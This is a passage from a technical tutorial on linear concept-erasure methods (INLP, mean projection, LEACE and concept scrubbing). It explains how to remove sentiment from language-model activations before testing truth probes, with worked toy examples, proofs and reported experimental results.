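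In another experiment, they erased the writer's dialect from representations of tweets and tested how well a classifier could still tell happy tweets from sad ones. When the dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. When one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Successful erasure should cause some of that loss, because the classifier could no longer use dialect as a clue. But the balanced result suggests that a classifier without that clue should still reach about 76%, so INLP seems to have removed some sentiment as well. In this skewed setting, most of the drop came after about 180 rounds.

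The first round of INLP can have little effect, as the 2022 comparison with R-LACE shows. On BERT activations of biographies, reduced beforehand to 300 coordinates, one round lowered accuracy at predicting gender from 99.3% to 99.0%. After 100 rounds, gender accuracy was 53.2%, about the majority rate, but accuracy at predicting professions had dropped from 79.1% to 71.9%. R-LACE lowered gender accuracy to 52.5% by removing one direction, and profession accuracy was still 78.9%.

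The problem is worse for labels with more than two values, because each round then removes several directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, erased three grammatical properties from BERT and measured how well the model could still predict words. They compared INLP with mean projection, which deletes only the differences between class averages. BERT's accuracy before erasure was 94.1%.

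| Property erased | Directions removed by INLP | Directions removed by mean projection | Word accuracy after INLP | Word accuracy after mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role (41 classes) | 779 | 41 | 8.7% | 79.5% |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 765 | 45 | 14.6% | 65.4% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 240 | 12 | 73.0% | 86.9% |

For the first two properties, deleting equally many random directions did even more harm than INLP, so the collapse doesn't show whether BERT uses grammar to predict words. Erasing two-valued sentiment should remove far fewer dimensions. But a hundred rounds of INLP could still delete a large share of the variation in a dataset's activations, even in a model with 8,192 coordinates, such as Llama 3.3 70B. Ying and colleagues put the effective dimensionality of their truth data in that model at under 100, because most of the variation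 lies along a small number of directions.

### Damage to a probe that ignored sentiment

INLP can also make a truth probe's score depend on sentiment when it didn't before. In the toy model, the best truth probe before erasure uses only the second coordinate, which equals 0.8y. After the first round, that coordinate equals 0.48z + 0.8y, so a probe with the same weights now includes the sentiment term 0.48z in its score.

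Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this mixing can happen even when the concept and the target occupy separate coordinates and the concept's coordinates predict it perfectly. The target's features need only also help separate the examples closest to the classifier's boundary. The classifier can then widen its margin by giving those features some weight, and the first projection mixes them with the concept. Later projections can't undo the mixing, and enough of them can shrink every activation to zero.

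Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so erasing only the concept would not have changed their accuracy. In one test, the classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the contradiction and negation labels were correlated, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance. It didn't when the labels were uncorrelated, which is somewhat reassuring for experiments with balanced datasets. But on artificial sentences, accuracy fell to chance even without a correlation. The classifiers' weights were fixed in these tests, and retraining might have recovered some accuracy.

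Stopping as soon as the target's accuracy drops isn't safe either. On the artificial sentences, when the labels agreed 80% of the time, changing the supposedly erased concept at that point shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than it shifted the original classifier's.

### Mean projection

The last column of the toy table shows a much simpler remedy, *mean projection*, which projects out the difference-of-means direction for sentiment once. In the toy model this direction is (1, 0), so only the second coordinate, 0.8y, remains. This single step removes sentiment and leaves truth perfectly readable. By the condition in *LEACE*, mean projection always works on the data used to compute the averages, although LEACE can achieve the same guarantee with a smaller change to the activations.

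Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the original gender experiments with both INLP and mean projection. On word vectors with two gender classes, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to reach about the same level. They also listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after erasure. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, while the full 35 rounds of INLP changed 43.

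INLP raised the agreement between the word vectors and human similarity ratings from 0.373 to 0.489, but the improvement seems to come from removing dimensions, regardless of which ones, rather than from the extra rounds removing subtler traces of gender. Mean projection followed by 34 random projections raised the agreement to 0.478 on average, and INLP's figure was within the range of those random runs.

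Mean projection has its own weakness, since a few extreme texts can pull a class's average far from most of the texts in that class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues suggest a more robust centre, the Tukey median, but it takes too long to compute in high dimensions. Checking the sentiment data for outliers is more practical.

### What INLP is still good for

Mean projection and LEACE are better than INLP for removing sentiment before a truth or morality test. INLP is still useful for finding how many separate directions carry a concept, because it produces an ordered list of perpendicular directions. Ying and colleagues used it this way in a two-stage procedure called Stratified INLP. Each of the first five directions they extracted from all their truth data was accurate across every kind of truth.

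The number of directions INLP finds can be far larger than the number an eraser has to delete, because INLP counts the directions from which a classifier can read the concept. In the toy model, INLP finds two directions for sentiment, though the model adds sentiment along only one.

INLP can also target sentiment that an overall average misses. In the biography experiment, each round used people from one randomly chosen profession to make gender hard to read within professions as well as across them. Du and colleagues found that part of the difference between good and bad events varies with writing style, so an experimenter could use text in one randomly chosen style each round.

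### Settings for a sentiment run

Logistic regression is a sensible default classifier. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that the direction found by a support vector machine, the other common choice, depends mainly on examples near the edge of each class and can fail to reflect how the rest are distributed.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, affects how much of the difference between the averages the first round removes. In the toy model, least-squares regression with penalty strength λ gives weights proportional to (0.64 + λ, −0.48). With no penalty, the first round leaves 60% of the difference, and with λ = 1 it leaves 28%. As the penalty grows, the first round approaches mean projection. A heavy penalty should therefore reduce the number of rounds needed. But a heavily penalised classifier may miss remaining sentiment, so the stopping check needs a separate classifier with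 a penalty tuned for accuracy.

The check also needs data that was not used to fit the projections. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, ran INLP on documents with positive and negative labels, then cross-validated a sentiment classifier on the same documents. Accuracy fell far below 50%, and almost to zero with word counts as features. This happens because the projection makes the class averages nearly identical in that dataset. Leaving out one document shifts its class average slightly away from it, so the document ends up closer to the other class. Such a score can look like thorough erasure even when a probe could still detect sentiment in new texts. It is safest to fit the projections on one part of the data, train fresh sentiment and truth probes on another, and test them on a third.

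The stopping rule should use log loss alongside accuracy, since accuracy alone would have ended the toy run too early. AUROC can make a run too long. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the class averages are equal. Suppose four pleasant texts score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four unpleasant ones all score 0. Both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.75, and an experimenter who waited for 0.5 would keep deleting directions after the linear guarantee already held. The rule also needs some tolerance, because with 400 balanced test statements, chance accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

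The number of rounds is a poor measure of how much INLP removed. The 779 directions in Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' table can't all be independent, since BERT has only 768 coordinates. In a second set of BERT activations, removing 738 directions lowered the rank (the number of independent dimensions) by only 425. The number of rounds also varied with the random seed. It is better to report the rank before and after erasure, the average cosine between original and erased activations, and the truth probe's score after every round. A score that drops sharply in the first few rounds is more suspicious than one that holds for fifty rounds and then declines as the activations run out of dimensions.

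## Erasing sentiment with LEACE

Like mean projection, LEACE gives pleasant and unpleasant texts the same average activation in a single step, with no stopping rule to choose. It also changes the activations as little as possible in doing so.

### Linear guardedness

Let X be the activation of a random text and Z its sentiment label, 1 for pleasant and 0 for unpleasant. A linear predictor gives the text a score w·X + c, and a loss function computes a penalty from the score and the label. A loss is *convex* if the penalty for an average of several scores is never larger than the average of their penalties. Squared error, the log loss of logistic regression and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex.

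Activations *linearly guard* the label if, for every non-negative convex loss, no choice of w and c gives a lower expected loss than the best constant score. A constant score is the same for every text, so a linear probe trained on guarded activations can do no better than a guess based on how common each label is.

*LEACE* proves that this condition is equivalent to two others that are much easier to check. One is that both classes have the same mean activation. The other is that every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z, so no coordinate tends to rise or fall with the label. For a two-valued label, the proof has three short steps.

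**Equal means imply guardedness.** Suppose we replace any linear predictor's score for each text with the average score of that text's class. Because the loss is convex, this can't raise the expected loss. If both classes have the same mean activation μ, both average scores are w·μ + c, so the new predictor gives every text the same score. The original predictor therefore does no better than a constant one.

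**Guardedness implies zero covariance.** Let p be the share of pleasant texts. Under log loss, the best constant predictor gives every text a probability p of being pleasant, and its weights are all zero. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights at that point is

E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z)

If some coordinate had non-zero covariance with the label, a small change in its weight would lower the loss, so the constant predictor would not be the best.

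**Zero covariance is the same as equal means.** Write m₁ and m₀ for the mean activations of pleasant and unpleasant texts. EleutherAI, a research group whose members helped develop LEACE, gives the identity

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

The factor p(1 − p) is positive whenever both labels occur, so one side is zero exactly when the other is.

### The formula

LEACE is an *affine* map, r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector. The cross-covariance v = Cov(X, Z) is a vector with one entry per coordinate of X. Adding a constant doesn't affect covariance, so the erased activations have cross-covariance Pv with the label, and r guards the label exactly when Pv = 0. Many matrices satisfy this, including the zero matrix. LEACE is the map that satisfies it with the smallest mean squared change to the activations, E‖r(X) − X‖².

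Let μ be the mean activation and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, whose (i, j) entry is the covariance between coordinates i and j. A superscript + denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists.

1. **Centre.** Subtract the mean: x̃ = x − μ.
2. **Whiten.** Compute u = Wx̃, where W = (Σ^½)⁺. The coordinates of u are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. **Project.** The whitened cross-covariance is q = Wv. Remove the component of u along it: u′ = u − q(q·u)/(q·q).
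4. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by W⁺, which undoes step 2.
5. **Restore the mean.** Add μ back.

Whitening keeps the change small. In the whitened space, the component along q is uncorrelated with all the perpendicular components, so they can't help rebuild what step 3 deletes. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of whitened ones and loses only its share of the deleted component. Since this is the smallest possible change to each coordinate separately, LEACE also minimises the total change however the coordinates are weighted.

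For a two-valued label, the five steps reduce to

r(x) = x − v · [w·(x − μ)] / (w·v), with w = Σ⁺v

The vector w contains the weights of the least-squares regression that predicts sentiment from the activation. LEACE uses this regression to predict a text's sentiment, then moves the activation along the difference of means until the prediction is neutral.

### LEACE in the toy model

Take the toy model with truth and sentiment uncorrelated and almost no noise. The mean activation is zero, and

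Σ = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64], v = (1, 0), w = (1, −0.75)

The truth terms cancel in the score w·x, so the score equals the sentiment z. LEACE subtracts z times (1, 0), which is the term z·a that the model added, and leaves y·b = (0.6y, 0.8y).

The table compares this with mean projection and with the first round of INLP.

| | INLP, round one | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used to measure sentiment | (0.8, −0.6) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
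| Direction of the change | (0.8, −0.6) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Pleasant and true | (0.96, 1.28) | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Pleasant and false | (−0.24, −0.32) | (0, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Unpleasant and true | (0.24, 0.32) | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Unpleasant and false | (−0.96, −1.28) | (0, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Distance left between sentiment averages | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared change | 0.64 | 1.36 | 1 |

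INLP and LEACE measure sentiment along the same direction, because (0.8, −0.6) and (1, −0.75) are multiples of each other. But INLP then moves the activation along the classifier's weights, whereas LEACE moves it along the difference of means. After LEACE, the second coordinate is still 0.8y, so a truth probe that uses only that coordinate gives every statement the same score as before.

Noise changes only the first coordinate of the result. If the noise has variance s² in each coordinate, LEACE sets the first coordinate to 0.48/(0.64 + s²) times the second and leaves the second unchanged. These results assume that truth and sentiment are uncorrelated in the data. When they are correlated, the difference of means includes some of the truth direction. A variant called SPLINCE is meant to solve this problem by keeping the activations' covariance with the target fixed.

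*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the contrast with INLP. It considers activations of the form (S + kN, N), where the sign of S determines the label and N is unrelated to it. Whenever k is not zero, deleting the direction of the regression weights takes two steps and removes both dimensions, however strong the penalty on large weights, although a single edit along the difference of means would be enough.

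The same example shows that INLP depends on the choice of coordinates, because changing k only remixes the same two numbers. Jin and colleagues saw the same dependence when they ran ten rounds of iterative erasure on activations from a video model, then trained a new probe to detect whether a hand was touching something. The probe's average AUROC was 0.665 when they erased in the original coordinates and 0.776 when they erased in reversibly remixed ones. LEACE with an exact covariance matrix gives equivalent results in any coordinates, so it doesn't matter whether an experimenter standardises the activations first.

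Mean projection is closely related to LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two are identical when the activations have zero mean and are white. Even when they differ, both delete only one direction, v, and an invertible linear map converts one set of erased activations into the other. A truth probe trained from scratch, with no penalty on its weights, will therefore do equally well on either. LEACE changes the activations less, which matters when the probe has a weight penalty, when an old probe is reused, or when the edited activations go back into the model.

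### How many dimensions a label costs

A two-valued label has one difference of means, so LEACE removes one dimension. With K classes, the differences between each class average and the overall average have a weighted sum of zero, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) gives this bound, along with a bound of N for N numerical labels. To erase a sentiment rating from one to five, LEACE removes one dimension if the rating is coded as a number and up to four if the ratings are coded as separate classes. To erase separate numerical ratings of valence and arousal, it removes up to two.

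Erasing a numerical rating guarantees less than erasing five classes. For a numerical label, the theorem covers only squared error, and the eraser removes only what rises or falls steadily with the rating. Suppose a model has a direction for how emotional a text is, on which delightful and horrible texts both score high and neutral ones score low. If the ratings are spread evenly around neutral, their covariance with this direction is zero, so the eraser doesn't remove it. A linear probe could still tell neutral texts from emotional ones. Erasing five classes would prevent that, but it removes more dimensions and requires estimating more averages.

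### Limits of the guarantee

Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In the earlier example, four pleasant texts scored 1, 1, 1 and −3 and four unpleasant ones scored 0. Both groups average zero, yet a cut-off at 0.5 labels seven of the eight texts correctly. *MANCE* (2026), which proposes a nonlinear eraser, therefore overstates the guarantee when it says that LEACE leaves no linear classifier above the majority rate. Logistic regression wouldn't find this cut-off, because its loss is lowest when the weights are zero, but a search that maximised accuracy directly might.

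The theorem also doesn't cover nonlinear probes, and *MANCE* notes that they can use differences in spread between classes with equal averages. It doesn't cover subgroups either. Pleasant and unpleasant texts can have the same average activation overall but different averages among true statements, or among texts in one style.

The guarantee also applies only to the kind of activation used for fitting. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) fitted LEACE to activations averaged over all tokens, and notes that this doesn't constrain individual tokens. Similarly, an eraser fitted at the full stop of each statement may leave sentiment readable at the word before it.

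### Too few examples, too many coordinates

In practice, an experimenter has to estimate the difference of means from a sample, and the guarantee holds exactly only for that sample. To measure how much this matters, Jin and colleagues generated artificial activations with 1,024 independent coordinates and labeled each one by the sign of its first coordinate. They then deleted the estimated difference of means, trained a new probe on 2,000 fresh examples, and tested it on another 2,000.

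| Examples used to fit the eraser | AUROC of a new probe |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 |
| True direction known | 0.499 |

A rough calculation explains these numbers. Each estimated average is slightly off in every coordinate, and the errors add up. With n examples, d coordinates of variance 1 and balanced classes, the error in the difference between the averages has a squared length of about 4d/n. For 100 examples that is 41, but the true difference has a squared length of only about 2.5. The estimated direction is then mostly noise, and deleting it leaves about 97% of the true difference. Even with 8,000 examples, about 41% remains. A probe with more training data could probably have scored higher than 0.572.

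Real activations show the same pattern. Jin and colleagues fitted LEACE to the video model's activations, using a covariance estimate designed for small samples. A new probe still detected contact with an AUROC of 0.876 with 100 images and 0.647 with 6,000.

This is a serious problem for a hand-written sentiment dataset. Fifty topics with eight statements each make only 400 examples, while an activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 coordinates. The problem may be somewhat less severe than in the artificial case, because real activations vary mostly along a small number of directions and the errors are small along the others. One remedy is to write statements on many more topics. Another is to reduce the activations to their few hundred most variable directions before erasure, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with BERT. The truth probe trained before erasure must then use the reduced activations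 too, or the comparison will confuse information lost in the reduction with information lost in the erasure.

Testing LEACE on the data used to fit it can't show whether sentiment survives in other data. Once the sentiment classes have equal averages in that sample, the gradient of the log loss is zero at zero weights, so a logistic probe trained on the same sample gives every input the same prediction. Jin and colleagues got an AUROC of exactly 0.500 this way and treat it only as a check on the algebra. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) uses such a check to confirm that Pv is zero to within rounding error, and warns that sentiment-like dependence can survive in other data. LEACE therefore needs the same three-way data split as INLP.

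Errors in the covariance matrix do less harm than errors in the difference of means. In the short formula, any weights w give Pv = 0 as long as w·v is not zero, so a poor estimate of Σ changes the activations more than necessary but still erases sentiment. The estimate can therefore be stabilised, and the astronomy study did this by adding a thousandth of the average variance to each diagonal entry of Σ. As the added amount grows, LEACE approaches mean projection.

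Some stabilising is wise whenever there are fewer examples than coordinates. Without it, the regression can usually fit the training labels perfectly, and LEACE then shifts each training text's activation by an amount that depends only on the text's label. The regression makes mistakes on new texts, so their shifts don't depend only on their labels. A truth probe trained on the shifted training activations and tested on the new ones may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

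### Oracle LEACE

If every text has a sentiment label, including the test texts, EleutherAI's *oracle LEACE* can make a smaller edit by using the label itself in place of the regression's estimate. With balanced classes, it subtracts half the difference of means from each pleasant activation and adds the same amount to each unpleasant one. In the toy model, this shifts pleasant statements by (−1, 0) and unpleasant ones by (1, 0), which leaves y·b and all of the noise unchanged and removes no dimension.

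However, oracle LEACE can write the sentiment label into the activations. Suppose one coordinate is always a whole number and averages 0.2 higher for pleasant texts. Oracle LEACE lowers the pleasant values by 0.1 and raises the unpleasant ones by 0.1. The averages now match, but every pleasant value ends in .9 and every unpleasant one in .1, so a nonlinear probe that could barely detect sentiment before can now identify it perfectly. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE can't add information in this way because its output depends only on the activation, so it is the better choice for experiments that later use a nonlinear probe to look for leftover sentiment.

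EleutherAI also derived the smallest edit that an eraser can make when it can be any function of the activation and doesn't use test labels. Computing this edit requires the probability that a text is pleasant given its exact activation, which is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

### The first experiments

The experiments in *LEACE* erased gender and grammar. On BERT activations of short biographies, LEACE removed one dimension, after which logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE ran about a hundred times faster than the adversarial method R-LACE.

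For each profession, the same experiment compared the share of women whom the profession classifier identified correctly with the share of men. The typical gap was 0.198 before erasure and 0.084 after it. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased activations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap also rose, to 0.158. No linear classifier could detect gender across the whole dataset, yet the retrained classifier's accuracy still differed between men and women in the same profession. A truth probe retrained after sentiment erasure could behave in the same way.

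A second experiment erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model still predicted hidden words. There were 18 tags, so LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, yet a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and hurt BERT's predictions most at layer 11, whereas INLP hurt them most at layer 6. The LEACE result is more credible evidence of where part of speech matters, because INLP deleted so much other information.

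### Concept scrubbing

Sentiment erased at one layer can reappear in later ones, because those layers are nonlinear and can turn traces that a linear probe misses into a new linear signal. *LEACE* also introduces *concept scrubbing*, which erases a concept at every layer during the forward pass (the computation that takes a text from the first layer to the last). It fits an eraser on the activations entering the first layer, applies it, runs the edited activations through that layer, and fits the next eraser on the result. The erasers are fitted in sequence because each edit changes what the later layers receive, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model might not remove everything.

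The researchers scrubbed part of speech from seven models, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and another four million for testing. The table gives the prediction loss for four of the models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL (spectral attribute removal) is the equivalent of mean projection for labels with several classes. The random control deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency.

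| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes these results as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech. They probably do, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't make a model worse than that, so some of the damage presumably comes from feeding the later layers activations unlike those in training. The gap between LEACE and SAL also shows how much the measured effect depends on the eraser. The random control is weak, as in the sentiment studies, because random directions usually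 hold little of the variation.

Scrubbing with LEACE can also become unstable because LEACE, unlike an orthogonal projection, can lengthen a vector. At certain layers in some models, the activations grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. The researchers fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the SAL matrix just enough to keep the total variance from rising. The mixture still removes the linear information about the label, because if both matrices send v to zero, so does any weighted average of them.

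Scrubbing is unnecessary when the truth probe reads the same layer as the eraser. It suits a more ambitious experiment to test whether a model can still work out what is true when sentiment is linearly unreadable at every layer. Erasing two-valued sentiment would remove only one dimension per layer, so it should do much less damage than erasing part of speech. The experimenter would still need to test a new sentiment probe at every layer, because erasers that differ between layers can fail without obvious signs. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) tried to delete a direction for pain from 25 models by simple projection. When they used a different direction at each layer, the component they were measuring fell by only about 40%.

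## What happens when sentiment and the target are correlated

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that truth and sentiment are uncorrelated. If the true statements in a dataset are more often pleasant than the false ones, the difference between the average activations of pleasant and unpleasant statements reflects truth as well as sentiment. An eraser that makes those averages equal therefore also removes some information about truth.

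### How the labels tilt the erased direction

In the toy model, an activation is x = z·a + y·b + noise. LEACE and mean projection both delete the direction of the covariance between x and the sentiment label z. With balanced labels, z and y each have variance 1, and their covariance is the label correlation ρ. The noise depends on neither, so

Cov(x, z) = Var(z)·a + Cov(y, z)·b = a + ρb

When the labels are uncorrelated, both erasers delete the sentiment direction a. In the invented dataset with 45, 5, 5 and 45 statements, the correlation ρ is 0.8, and they delete a + 0.8b = (1.48, 0.64) instead.

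Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. Deleting one of the two dimensions leaves only the position along the perpendicular direction, (−0.397, 0.918), which is

−0.397z + 0.496y + noise

The table gives the average position of each kind of statement and the result of applying an eraser fitted on balanced labels, which deletes only a.

| Statement | Share of the data | Balanced eraser | Correlated eraser |
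|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and true | 45% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Pleasant and false | 5% | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Unpleasant and true | 5% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Unpleasant and false | 45% | −0.80 | −0.10 |

The best cut-off for truth is zero in both cases. It classifies about 94.5% of the statements correctly after the balanced eraser but only about 62% after the correlated one. Accuracy is lower because the correlated eraser leaves pleasant truths and unpleasant falsehoods, which make up 90% of the data, only 0.2 apart. Testing on equal numbers of all four kinds of statement would raise the 62% to 77%, still far below 94.5%.

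A least-squares truth probe would score about 98% on the original activations. An experimenter who saw accuracy fall to 62% after erasure might well conclude that the probe had relied mostly on sentiment, even though truth can be predicted with 94.5% accuracy without using sentiment.

The main cause is the correlation between sentiment and truth in the collected statements, not the overlap between a and b. Even if the truth direction were (0, 1), perpendicular to the sentiment direction, accuracy would be 97.7% after the balanced eraser and 66% after the correlated one. A model can therefore fail the test even if it stores the two concepts separately.

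### When a classifier chooses the direction

INLP removes the direction of a classifier's weights rather than the difference between averages, and that direction can tilt towards truth for another reason. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a classifier that maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. The classifier gives the target (here, truth) some weight if the target also separates the labels of the concept being erased (here, sentiment) among the examples nearest the boundary. When the concept occupies a single coordinate, the target gets weight only under that condition. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if it is trained for long enough on separable data.

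This takes little correlation, as a small example shows. The first coordinate is sentiment, at strength 1 or 3, and the second is truth. The four kinds of statement are equally common.

| Statement | Activation | After one round of INLP | After mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly pleasant and true | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Strongly pleasant and false | (3, −1) | 2.83 | −1 |
| Mildly unpleasant and false | (−1, −1) | 0 | −1 |
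| Strongly unpleasant and true | (−3, 1) | −2.83 | 1 |

A classifier that uses only sentiment has a margin of 1. One that weights both coordinates equally has a margin of 1.41, so INLP deletes the direction (1, 1). Mild truths and mild falsehoods then have the same position, so no later step can separate them. The two labels are uncorrelated in this dataset and agree only among the mild statements, but those statements determine the margin. The difference between the averages of the positive and negative statements points along sentiment alone, so mean projection and LEACE leave truth untouched.

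Kumar and colleagues ran INLP on classifiers that did not use the concept being removed. On artificial sentences, accuracy collapsed in fewer rounds when the concept and target labels agreed more often. On two sets of tweets, where the concept was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60%.

They also tested adversarial removal, which trains a network to do its main task while making a probe for the concept fail. In the dataset on contradictions and negation words, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that was higher when the concept and target labels agreed more often. Even perfect removal should leave this much accuracy, because the target's own features predict the concept that well. The probe's accuracy therefore can't show whether the concept is gone. The classifiers did still depend on the concept. On the artificial sentences, adversarial training introduced a dependence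 that ordinary training had not produced.

*LEACE* cites this work as a reason to avoid INLP. The method avoids the tilt caused by maximising a margin, but not the ρb term, which is present in the averages.

### Sentiment left among the true statements

The correlated eraser in the toy model also leaves sentiment behind, with its sign reversed. Among true statements, the pleasant ones average 0.10 and the unpleasant ones 0.89, and the same gap appears among the false statements. A probe that ranks true statements by this coordinate, treating higher values as more unpleasant, has an AUROC of 0.87.

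Across the whole dataset, the averages for pleasant and unpleasant statements are both zero, because 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × (−0.89) ≈ 0. A linear sentiment probe trained on all the statements therefore can't detect sentiment. *Conditional leakage* is information about an erased concept that reappears when the target label is held fixed.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, from November 2026, proves that this happens whenever the labels are correlated and the erased activations still contain a linear truth signal. Suppose a linear score averages g₁ on true statements and g₀ on false ones, whatever their sentiment, so that it has no conditional leakage on average. Let β be the share of truths among pleasant statements minus the share among unpleasant ones, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the toy model. The score's average on pleasant statements then exceeds its average on unpleasant ones by

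β(g₁ − g₀)

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones on average. Any linear score that does distinguish them must also vary with sentiment among statements with the same truth label.

The same argument applies to a perfect eraser, which makes the activations statistically independent of sentiment, so even nonlinear probes can't recover it. If the erased activations still carry information about truth, they must also carry information about sentiment once the truth label is known. A stronger eraser can't solve this problem, because truth predicts sentiment in the data and the eraser has to cancel that prediction.

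### How large the effects are in practice

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* measured both effects on 19,237 chest X-rays. The target was a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. The table gives AUROCs for the main image model, RAD-DINO. The last two rows compare only images with the same diagnosis. The last column is for an eraser fitted within each diagnosis.

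| Probe | Original | LEACE | Within-class eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Tube, linear, same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, best probe, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear diagnosis probe's score by 0.176. About 73% of that drop came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without, mostly a treated collapsed lung against an untreated healthy one. These two kinds of image correspond to pleasant truths and unpleasant falsehoods in the toy model.

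Much of the 0.606 for tubes seems to be estimation error. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the same images they tested, the linear probe scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. The within-class eraser lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. The leakage the theorem predicts was therefore present but fairly small here.

A common check, comparing the probe's AUROC with the ceiling for guessing from the diagnosis alone, would have missed the leakage. That ceiling is 0.5 + β/2, about 0.886. The best tube probe without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804 after LEACE, so it would have been easy to conclude that the activations revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. The equivalent ceiling in the toy model is 0.90.

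Conditional leakage also occurs in text. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* erased gender from BERT activations for biographies of surgeons and nurses, in which gender predicted profession about 88% of the time. After LEACE, separate linear probes for each profession still identified gender with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for men and women) of 97.5%, compared with 99.3% before. Pronouns make gender unusually easy to identify in biographies, so sentiment might leak less.

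The loss of target accuracy is fairly predictable. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* assumes that a truth score is normally distributed with equal spread for all four kinds of statement, and that it separates truths from falsehoods by Δ standard deviations among both pleasant and unpleasant statements. After erasure, the AUROC for pleasant truths against unpleasant falsehoods is

Φ((1 − β)Δ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For statements with the same sentiment it is Φ(Δ/√2). In the toy model, Δ is 1.98 after erasure, which gives 0.61 and 0.92. On 85 pairs of facial attributes in four image models, a version of this formula that used only measurements from before erasure predicted the loss on such mixed comparisons with an average error of about 0.003. An experimenter could make the same prediction for truth. A drop of about the predicted size would be no evidence that truth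 and sentiment share a direction.

### Balancing and reweighting the data

The most direct remedy is to make ρ zero in the data used to fit the eraser. Writing a two-by-two dataset from the start is best. Another option is to discard statements from an existing dataset until the four cells are equal, but this leaves only 20 of the 100 statements in the invented dataset.

Reweighting keeps every statement but gives each a weight equal to 25% divided by its cell's share of the data, so the rare statements count 5 times and the common ones 0.56 times. In the toy model, the weighted covariance with sentiment is a, apart from sampling error, and truth accuracy after erasure returns to 94.5%. But ten of the 100 statements carry half the total weight. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is only 36. This reduction is a serious drawback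 because linear erasers already need thousands of examples to estimate a direction well.

Balancing can also leave conditional leakage if sentiment has a different direction in true statements than in false ones, perhaps because the two sets use different wording. An eraser fitted on balanced data removes only the average of the two directions, which leaves opposite traces of sentiment in the two groups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that LEACE leaves some conditional leakage whenever the two directions aren't parallel, even if the labels are uncorrelated.

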